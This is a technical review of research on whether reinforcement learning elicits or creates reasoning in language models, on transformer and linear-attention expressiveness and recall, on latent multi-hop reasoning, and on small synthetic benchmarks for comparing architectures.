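| Model or change | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
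| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The base and trained models chose different tokens at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions in the base model's output recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. Using only "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 tokens per answer from the trained model. By the earlier count of information, just specifying which 250 positions to change can take about 1,500 bits. The trained model also chose the tokens after processing the problem, so they could contain part of the solution. Because "Alright" is the same for every problem and can't contain any of the solution, the case that the ability was already in the base model is much stronger for that 35%, as it was for the constant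 shifts and random weight changes.

In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, only 2.2% of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were numbers, and about three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. "Wait", often taken as a sign that a model is checking its work, was rare among them. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The trained model uses the word almost six times per answer, so its placement evidently matters.

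At $k=256$, the base model again caught up with the trained model, solving 61.6% of the problems compared with 61.4%. With borrowed tokens, the base model solved 67.5%. This lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not quite significant over the unaided base model. Borrowing used more computation for the same number of attempts because it requires running two models. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%.

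The trained model's attempts were less varied than the base model's. Its 16 attempts at a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 with borrowed tokens. It had learned useful choices, but its own attempts were too similar to make full use of them. A low pass@256 after training is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned nothing new. The higher score with borrowed tokens also doesn't show that training created new solutions, since the base model might have found them with more attempts.

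### "Okay", "Alright" and "Chicken"

A single opening word can have an even larger effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the 7-billion-weight base version of Olmo 3 begin every answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model's accuracy from 72% to 87%. To choose an opening without using any correct answers, they took 20 that each model was likely to write anyway and picked the one after which repeated answers to a problem agreed most often.

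Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. It raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's cue from 0.04 to 0.58. After the first two tokens, the models with and without reinforcement learning made similar predictions when they continued the same text.

This is a larger share of the gain than "Alright" recovered on the AIME problems, possibly because the trained models differ. Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on a standard set of competition problems, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues used another problem set and chose a checkpoint at step 460. More or harder training may change the model's choices later in a response in ways that an opening word can't reproduce.

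"Okay" has this effect because of the training data. Olmo's developers added a *mid-training* stage between pretraining and post-training. In this stage, the model still predicts the next token, but on a more selective mixture of text. The mixture included reasoning traces written by other models, and 83% of these traces began with "Okay".

To test the connection, Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated a shorter version of this stage with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When made to begin its answers with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

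These edits change what selection implies for the second premise, that nobody trained the model for the task. The base model could reason before reinforcement learning, but its mid-training text contained many worked examples of reasoning. An ability can therefore be latent in a base model and still have been thoroughly taught by its training data. None of the openings the team tried helped Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier work they cite found that reinforcement learning also brings limited gains on that model. This fits the idea that the openings and reinforcement learning both depend on what earlier training supplied.

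### New combinations of old steps

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained their own models on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had been trained on before reinforcement learning. The models had 100 million weights, and the pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer only if every step was correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

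On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Training on problems that were much too easy or too hard was less effective.

Reinforcement learning still relied on basic knowledge from pretraining. In a second experiment, the models had to apply their arithmetic to a new kind of story, such as one about schools instead of zoos. Reinforcement learning failed if the new stories made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough, even though those stories contained only the simplest problems.

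Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how training on single steps can help a model solve problems that need several. If the steps are independent, their success rates multiply. Raising each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from $0.3^5\approx0.0024$ to $0.7^5\approx0.168$, about 70 times as high. They tested this on four artificial algebra systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained only on single operations and tested on chains of two to five. Success on the chains rose, and the product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted it fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. Performance fell on some problems, including single steps, because the training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when individual skills get worse.

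They call the result a new ability because they consider a model to lack an ability if it fails all 128 attempts. The five-step example doesn't quite meet that standard. With a success rate of 0.0024, a model has about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000, so whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed.

The same difficulty affects the whole debate, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Strictly speaking, then, reinforcement learning never makes an impossible answer possible. But if a solution would turn up once in a trillion attempts, it isn't useful to say that the base model "can" produce it. An ability has to be reliable, so the increase from 0.24% to 17% is progress towards one. It is also what one would expect if reinforcement learning made existing steps more reliable.

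Some researchers have looked inside the network for anything new that training adds. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper tracked how strongly each feature was associated with words typical of reasoning. Training on hard problems strengthened 35 features that other training did not, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones.

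These features may have existed before training, because the test was whether a feature's score rose during training, and the researchers had fitted the autoencoder to a model at the end of its training. Having more features that looked new also didn't mean better reasoning. On MATH-500, a model trained only on the hard problems scored 65.0%, compared with 72.2% for one trained on all the problems. The rare rewards on hard problems often went to bad solutions. In one case the model answered a geometry question with just "40", which happened to be correct. Rewarding that answer would reinforce answering without reasoning.

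### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can do at the start. Qu's scheme uses two measurements. One is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each necessary step when someone tells it which step to do. They give three cases:

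- **Amplification.** The model has the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. Training makes these more frequent, mostly raising pass@1.
- **Composition-limited.** The model has the steps but almost never puts them together. Training can raise pass@k at large $k$ too, if it finds any complete solutions to reward.
- **Acquisition-limited.** The model lacks some of the steps. It needs other training first, such as worked examples.

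Yue and colleagues' benchmarks would mostly fall under amplification, and the longer word problems and algebra chains under composition. The word problems set in an unfamiliar kind of story are close to the acquisition-limited case.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights learned F alone or both operations from worked examples, and some also saw examples of sequences that mixed them. All then went through the same reinforcement learning on mixed sequences. The table gives pass@1 on new sequences before and after it:

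| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, 300 mixed sequences | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| F and G | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, 100 mixed sequences | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| F and G, 300 mixed sequences | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 test sequences in 64 attempts each. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero but raised Gemma to 48%. Qu attributes Gemma's improvement to rare successes on its training problems. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough to start the learning.

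The Gemma result is hard to classify as either selection or creation. Training reinforced solutions that the model already produced, but so few of its attempts had succeeded that almost any test would have recorded none. The result also shows that test scores can mislead anyone comparing designs, since the three models all scored zero on the test but had very different prospects for improvement.

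The second measurement did less well than the first. Models that had seen G only inside mixed sequences still failed almost every time when asked to perform G alone, so under the scheme they should have been acquisition-limited. Yet they used G correctly in some sequences and improved with training. Qu concedes that the experiments do not establish that measuring the steps adds anything to measuring complete solutions. The table supports the simpler rule that reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success.

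### Larger training runs

Almost all of these models had 32 billion weights or fewer, many had far fewer, and most training runs were short. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, a project that trained for much longer. Its models kept gaining at large $k$ on some difficult programming tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of problem, but levelled off on other tasks.

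The training method can also change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the lack of expansion to problems that never produce a correct attempt, and proposes a curriculum to help the model solve them. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model trained with GRPO had the best pass@1 but scored below its base model at $k=512$. A method that makes wrong answers less likely without reinforcing right ones had an advantage that grew with $k$. The paper calls this genuine expansion, though a higher average at 512 attempts could also come from rare successes becoming more common.

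The largest run is *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper describes this as a phase of expansion followed by a phase of selection, which fits the small experiments better than either extreme view. But it attributes the early phase to reasoning patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining, so even the expansion would largely be a matter of drawing out existing abilities. Some of the early rise could also come from better formatting, since formatting changed first in Du, Tang and colleagues' much smaller model.

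An average over many problems can't settle this. A more informative test would be to sample the base model many more times on each problem that the trillion-weight model began to solve during the early phase, as Du, Tang and colleagues did with their 29 problems. Reading the solutions would show whether the base model reasoned correctly, guessed, or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

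## When a model fails, is the architecture or the training at fault?

A model that gets every sampled answer wrong gives a designer little idea of what to change. There are three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

- **The architecture can't compute the task.** No choice of weights would work, so the designer has to change the architecture or let the model take more steps.
- **Training doesn't find the solution.** Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't reach them. Different data, a different objective or an architecture that learns the task more easily may help.
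- **The ability doesn't show.** The weights support it, as with the latent abilities discussed earlier, and a better prompt or a small change to the model brings it out.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose a text describes five cups in a row and lists a series of swaps, and the model has to give the final order. A person would update the order after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately processes all the swaps in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. A longer list adds tokens but not layers, so the model has no additional sequential steps for working through the extra swaps.

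*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit of this kind by comparing transformers with *circuits*, which are networks of simple logic gates. In the class of circuits called $\text{TC}^0$, the depth stays the same however long the input is, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates compute "not", or the "and", "or" or "majority" of any number of inputs. The paper shows that these circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer does when it answers immediately, no matter what its weights are. If a problem lies outside $\text{TC}^0$, no training can make such a transformer solve it perfectly at every input length.

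The proof assumes that each number inside the network has at most about $\log n$ bits. Real models have fixed precision, so on long inputs this assumption allows them more bits than they have. But the limits the proof implies are weaker than they sound. They apply only to inputs above some length, which the theorem doesn't specify. They mostly concern perfect solutions, so a model might still be right most of the time. They also depend on unproved conjectures. Solving systems of linear equations probably lies outside $\text{TC}^0$, but nobody has ruled out that $\text{TC}^0$ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

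Transformers are efficient to train because they process all tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also causes the limit, and that any equally parallel architecture might have similar limits.

### Why written steps help

When a model writes a token and reads it back, it makes another pass through all its layers, starting from a result of the previous pass. In the cup example, it can write down the order after each swap, so that each pass has to handle only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of $n$ tokens:

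| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\text{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Also anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, they described weights that let a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, one step per token. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and slightly non-standard masking and normalisation. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

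### Two failures with different causes

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested small transformers on problems much like the one with the cups. In the hardest, called $A_5$, the input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. The model has to give the combined effect of the whole sequence, and a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

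Models that wrote down the running result after every element scored 100% at every length tested, up to 128 elements. Models that answered immediately lost track after a while, even though their training had supplied the correct running result at every position. How far they got depended on their depth:

| Layers | Elements tracked correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

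Neither more input nor the detailed training signal helped, so the architecture is the likely cause of the failure. But each doubling of the depth let the model track nearly four times as many elements. A large model's architecture may therefore be able to handle much harder tasks than the ones people see it fail on.

A second problem, $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$, also has 60 possible answers, but a shallow circuit can solve it at any length. Models that answered immediately got 25% right on 128 elements. We would expect this score from a model that computed the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the order of the elements, which leaves four possibilities, and then guessed. On a third problem, in which the order never matters, the models were always right. The architecture could have solved $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$ too, but training didn't produce the solution.

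(The claim that no shallow circuit can solve $A_5$ must itself rest on an unproved assumption. A proof would settle the open question about $\text{TC}^0$ that Kolaitis and Sengupta mention, since a computer can solve $A_5$ quickly by going through the elements one at a time.)

He and colleagues also gave the problems in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Without written steps, none of these models got more than 3% right on $A_5$, which the researchers take as confirmation of the limit. I don't think it is good evidence, because the models failed even with four elements, while a two-layer network can track eight. They did just as badly on the two problems that a shallow circuit can solve. The version in words also requires looking up each element in a table in the prompt, so a lack of suitable training seems more likely to explain the failures than a lack of depth.

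### Mixing full and linear attention

Ordinary attention, or full attention, searches all earlier positions at each new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Linear attention avoids this growth by compressing the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Hybrid models use both kinds of layer.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) compares full-attention and hybrid models on a chain of $L$ table lookups in which each result determines where to look next. A model with $L+1$ full-attention layers can do this, but a hybrid with $L-1$ can't, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear-attention layers follow each one. For two lookups, three full-attention layers are enough, but one full-attention layer and 4,096 linear ones are not. Earlier work had shown that small models with $L$ full-attention layers also fail, and the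 paper adds that even a huge number of linear layers can't make up for the missing full ones.

Unlike the limits based on $\text{TC}^0$, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It does require the model to be small compared with the prompt. If each layer has $H$ attention heads, each head works with $d$ numbers and each number has $p$ bits, the condition is

$$Hdp\le n^{\,2^{-4L-2}}.$$

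For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. Even if $Hdp$ were only 2, the prompt would need at least $2^{1024}$ tokens, a number with 309 digits. The theorem therefore proves a difference in principle between the two kinds of attention, but it doesn't rule out any hybrid that someone could build. Ye and colleagues say that its practical meaning needs checking.

### Recall that ordinary training doesn't teach

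Linear attention's known weakness is associative recall, and its fixed memory is the obvious suspect. In the simplest version, a layer turns each token into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and adds their product to a memory matrix $M$. To read from the memory, it multiplies the matrix by a query $q_t$:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=M_t^{\top}q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

If the query matches one key and is nearly perpendicular to the others, the output is close to the value stored with that key. Storing more pairs makes the keys overlap more, so the other values interfere with the output.

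Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how many key-value pairs a linear attention memory can hold. They trained small models to read a list of random pairs and then give the value for each key. A memory of $S$ numbers recalled about $S/32$ pairs, so one with 1,024 numbers recalled about 32 pairs. Increasing the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while keeping $S$ fixed made little difference. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens instead of 8,192, capacity fell to $S/36$ pairs.

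From this ratio, they predicted that one layer of the size used in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers on lists that grew gradually to 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet, a variant that corrects what the memory already holds for a key instead of just adding to it, recalled 3,442 pairs, and the simplest version recalled 3,018. The prediction was a little high, but they had based it on models with memories no larger than 4,096 numbers.

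Language models with the same amount of memory per layer do much worse after ordinary training. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave two models, each with about 340 million weights, a 2,048-token passage followed by a copy of it. The full-attention model correctly predicted 95.4% of the tokens in the copy, and the DeltaNet model 56%. With 4,096-token passages, the DeltaNet model got about 50% right. It scores the same without seeing the original, because many words are predictable from the words before them.

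After further training on copying, the DeltaNet model got 99.8% right at 4,096 tokens. Its memory was large enough all along, so the architecture wasn't preventing it from copying. But this success doesn't show that it had a latent ability to copy. The extra training adjusted the model's weights on copying itself, and before that training a long passage had hardly helped the model. The explanation that fits best is that ordinary training hadn't found a solution that the architecture allows. (The extra training had a cost, since accuracy on text without an original to copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.)

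### Changing the last fifth of training

Recall may too rarely help a model predict ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in the text complete a rare pair of tokens seen earlier in the same passage. Recall is especially useful for predicting these tokens. On them, the four kinds of linear attention tested had losses 0.12 to 0.22 higher than full attention, while on all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04.

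They therefore changed the last 20% of training in two ways. They copied some sentences to a later point in the same passage, which raised the share of such tokens to 2.86%. They also gave more weight to tokens that the model predicts better with the whole passage than with a window of at most 512 tokens. If the two probabilities are $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{short}}$, the weight is

$$w=\min\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}}{p_{\text{short}}},\,5\right)$$

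when the ratio exceeds about 2.7 and the short window provides enough context, and 1 otherwise. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 counts four times. This weighting can strengthen recall only where the model has begun to use the distant text, much as reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward.

Together, the two changes raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points and accuracy at answering questions by 5.2 points. They also closed the gap in loss on distant recall between all four kinds of linear attention and a full-attention model with ordinary training. The architecture and the numbers of training tokens and steps stayed the same. However, average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on two standard tests worsened, rising by 2.0. One linear model trained with both changes throughout scored 48.9% on the extraction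 tests, compared with 52.1% for full attention with ordinary training.

The architecture still matters. The full-attention model learned to copy from the same text without special help, and it also improved with the new training. Linear attention has enough memory, but it seems to need a stronger training signal to learn to use it. A designer could change the training data or look for a form of linear attention that learns recall more easily.

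### When a prompt or later training hides recall

The same experiments show how a prompt can hide both an ability and a difference between architectures. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a different one and tested whether the models gave the replacement. When they asked an ordinary question, full attention gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and the best linear model 14.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document, the scores rose to 73.8% and 60.3%.

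Later training can also disrupt recall. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hybrid models on written solutions to mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, one model with 9 billion weights found an item hidden in a text of about 256,000 tokens in 67.2% of cases. Afterward, it found the item in 9.4%. According to Zhou and colleagues, training on the solutions mostly rewards attention to nearby tokens, so it damages the matrices that compute queries and keys, which determine which tokens an attention head draws on.

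Restoring the query and key matrices from before fine-tuning to the full-attention layers, while leaving the other weights unchanged, raised a 5-billion-weight model from 65.4% to 76.4% on a harder version of the test without further training. The model also kept most of its gains in mathematics. This is a borderline case of a latent ability. The other weights could still do their part, but the restored matrices contain a great many weights from a model that was better at recall, so the fix supplied part of the ability.

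### Two facts without written steps

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. For a long time, models did badly on such questions when they had to answer immediately, even if they knew both facts, and some researchers suspected a basic limit. The theorems on fixed-depth transformers don't imply such a limit, because the number of lookups stays at two however long the prompt is.

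A model may answer a multi-step question correctly by using a shortcut. If its training text often mentions a person and a country together, the model may name the country without working out the step between them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

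Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to keep models from relying on shortcuts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

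One possible reason was that a model stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so by the time it had found Hay, it had already passed the layer containing her birthplace. But if storage were random and this were the only problem, models should still have answered about half the questions correctly. Forcing one model to store the facts in the right order also didn't help.

But the models succeeded when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and often when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial set-up can produce misleading failures as well as misleading successes.

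Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on eight-layer transformers trained on 40,000 invented facts. For 95% of these facts, the training data included questions that combined them with others. The remaining 5% appeared only on their own. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the larger group, but always failed if it came from the smaller one.

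The models had found the intermediate answer by about the fifth layer, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But when a fact appeared only on its own in training, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers learned only to pass it on. Training the upper layers further on the single facts, presented as internal vectors, largely fixed the problem, as did a design that runs the same layers twice. This may also explain why facts from pretraining were easier to combine, since ordinary text probably uses them in many different ways.

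Newer models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He chose the questions to make shortcuts difficult, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones right. Two models from 2025 did better, especially when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the question:

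| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with counting | Three hops | Three hops, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The counting is the same for every question, so it can't contain any part of the answer. It gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, though no more layers. Without it, an observer would have missed almost half of the three-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro can answer. (Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning remained hidden.)

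All the models he tested were at or near chance on four-hop problems, though he expects further improvement. The gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro shows that frontier models increasingly solve multi-hop problems without visible reasoning, so a failure in small or older models does not establish a fixed limit.

### How to diagnose a failure

The cases above suggest a series of tests, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

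1. **Try to bring the ability out.** Change the wording, add worked examples, repeat the question, add filler such as counting, and sample many answers. If a change that carries only a few bits of information is enough, the ability was already in the weights.
2. **Work out what the task demands.** Count the steps that have to follow one another and the items the model has to remember, and compare them with its depth and memory. A model that fails on a list of 50 pairs when it has room for 3,000 has some other problem.
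3. **Let the model write out its steps.** If it now succeeds, it has the necessary pieces but doesn't combine them in a single pass. That could be because it has too few layers or because, as with the invented facts, its training never required it to combine them.
4. **Train the same architecture on the task itself.** Use several random seeds, start with easy examples and supply intermediate results. Success proves that the architecture can do the task at that size. If the model instead fails beyond a length that grows with its depth or memory, the architecture is probably at fault. Any other failure leaves the question open, because training can miss a solution that exists, as it did with $A_4\times\mathbb{Z}_5$.
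5. **Change the ordinary training.** Add examples that reward the ability or give them more weight, and measure what the model loses elsewhere. Any competing architecture should get the same change, or the comparison will be unfair.
6. **Change the architecture.** An improvement is a good reason to adopt the new design, but it doesn't prove that the old one was incapable. Running the layers twice helped with two-hop questions, and so did extra training of the original network.

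## Do small tests of single skills predict which architecture works at scale?

Diagnosing a failure by changing the architecture takes a lot of compute, because every candidate design needs its own pretraining run. To use less compute, several teams since 2023 have picked one ability that language models need, turned it into an artificial task, and trained small models of each design on it. This helps only if the designs rank in the same order on the small task as they do after full-size training.

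### Recall and the gap between attention and convolutions

Gated convolutions were among the strongest low-compute alternatives to attention in 2023. A convolution gives each position a weighted sum of earlier vectors, with weights that depend only on how far back each vector is. Gating multiplies the result by a second version of the input. These models came close to attention in average loss. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights to find out what caused the remaining gap.

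They singled out tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same passage, such as "Rice" when an article mentions Tim Rice for the second time. Only 6.4% of tokens were of this kind, but they accounted for 82% of the gap on average. At about 350 million weights, RWKV, which the team counts as a gated convolution, had a loss of 1.34 on these tokens, compared with 0.69 for attention. A difference of 0.65 on 6.4% of tokens adds about 0.042 to the average loss, slightly more than the whole gap between the two models, because RWKV was a little better on the other tokens. An attention model with only 70 million weights predicted the repeated pairs better than a convolutional model 20 times as large.

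This was surprising, because designers had already tested gated convolutions on associative recall and the models had passed. In those tests, which used fewer than 50 different tokens, the models had to recall only a single item at a fixed position. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version with 8,192 different tokens and many questions per sequence. Two-layer attention models solved it with vectors of 64 numbers at every sequence length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions scored above 90% only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. A convolution that fetches the token ten places back does this at every position, but the distance to the matching item varies.

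The diagnosis suggested a small repair, which was to add three attention layers to a convolutional model. These are the results at about 360 million weights (lower perplexity is better):

| Design | Perplexity, all tokens | Perplexity, repeated rare pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| Three attention layers, active at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
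| Three attention layers, active only at tokens that occurred earlier | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| Three attention layers, active everywhere | 8.59 | 1.95 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. Adding attention at random tokens didn't help, but adding it at the tokens that might need recall closed most of the gap. Designers had mixed attention into convolutional models before, so the study mainly explained why the mixture works and how little attention it needs. Recall isn't the whole explanation, though, because the hybrid with attention active everywhere also beat the pure attention model on the other tokens.

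### Six tests and 500 models

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned this kind of test into a procedure for choosing designs. They used six tasks, each of which takes minutes of training:

- **In-context recall** is the version with many questions from *Zoology*.
- **Fuzzy recall** uses keys and values that are several tokens long.
- **Noisy recall** puts irrelevant tokens between the pairs.
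- **Selective copying** requires the model to repeat some tokens in order and skip the rest.
- **Compression** requires it to pack a sequence into one vector from which a feed-forward layer can rebuild it.
- **Memorisation** requires it to learn fixed pairs from the training data.

The team tested 21 two-block designs at several levels of difficulty. They gave all designs with a fixed-size memory the same amount of it, because more memory alone raises the scores. Different layers were good at different tasks. For example, Mamba did best at compression, and the convolutional design Hyena did best at fuzzy recall. Designs that alternated between kinds of layer were on average 8.1% more accurate than uniform ones.

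To see whether this carried over to language, the team trained more than 500 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Hybrids reached up to 20% lower perplexity than the best uniform designs with the same amount of computation, and they worked best with about 25% attention. As the team improved Hyena step by step, each increase in the average test score was accompanied by lower perplexity at scale.

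Those were versions of a single design, which is the easier case. The correlation was noisier across different families of architecture. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict performance at scale, probably because all the designs scored about the same on it. The ranking at scale also differed between models trained on ordinary tokens and models trained on single bytes, so a single set of test scores can't match both rankings. With bytes, the standard transformer had the highest perplexity at every budget.

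### A layer that mixes neighbouring tokens

The most thorough check so far concerns a very simple layer. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head marks each position with the token just before it. To do this, attention compares the position with every earlier one, although the right answer is always one place back. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, compares this to "shooting a bird with a cannon" and proposes a cheaper way to do it. A *Canon layer* mixes each vector $h_t$ with the three before it:

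$$h'_t=\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j\odot h_{t-j}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in a vector is multiplied by its own weight. The weights are learned and are the same at every position and for every input. In the recommended version, the model adds this mixture to the original vector instead of replacing the vector with it. The layer can go in four places: before attention, on attention's queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward part, and inside the feed-forward part. Using all four adds about 0.1% to the number of weights in a transformer with billions of them.

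In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, but 16 were enough after adding a Canon layer or a second ordinary layer. Olsson and colleagues had made a similar change to show that induction heads produce in-context learning, and models such as Mamba already contained a short convolution in one place. Allen-Zhu added a systematic study of where mixing nearby tokens helps and how much.

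The study used five artificial tasks and models of up to about 100 million weights:

| Task | What the model must do without writing out steps |
|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links, such as A to D to B to C, for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly |
| Capo | Memorise made-up biographies |
| Mano | Work out nested sums and products modulo 23 |
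| Lano | Write sentences that obey an artificial grammar |

On one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero at four steps, while one with Canon layers scored above 50% at eight. Canon layers brought smaller gains on the other tasks, with about 30% more breadth on Brevo and 10 to 15% more capacity on Capo. They helped noticeably even when their mixing weights were random and fixed.

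The comparison with previous-token heads doesn't fully explain these gains. In a second version of Depo, each link is 10 to 14 tokens long, far more than a Canon layer's window of four. The ordinary transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers was highly accurate at 16 steps. Adding Canon layers only to the first block recovered a small part of the gain. Allen-Zhu argues that the layers help a model learn much faster to take one step, then two, and so on.

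### Sixty-four large runs

At first, Canon's advantage disappeared on real text. For models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies, the gain was smaller than the 2 to 4 point variation in scores between random seeds. Either the small tests were misleading or the experiment was too weak to show the difference.

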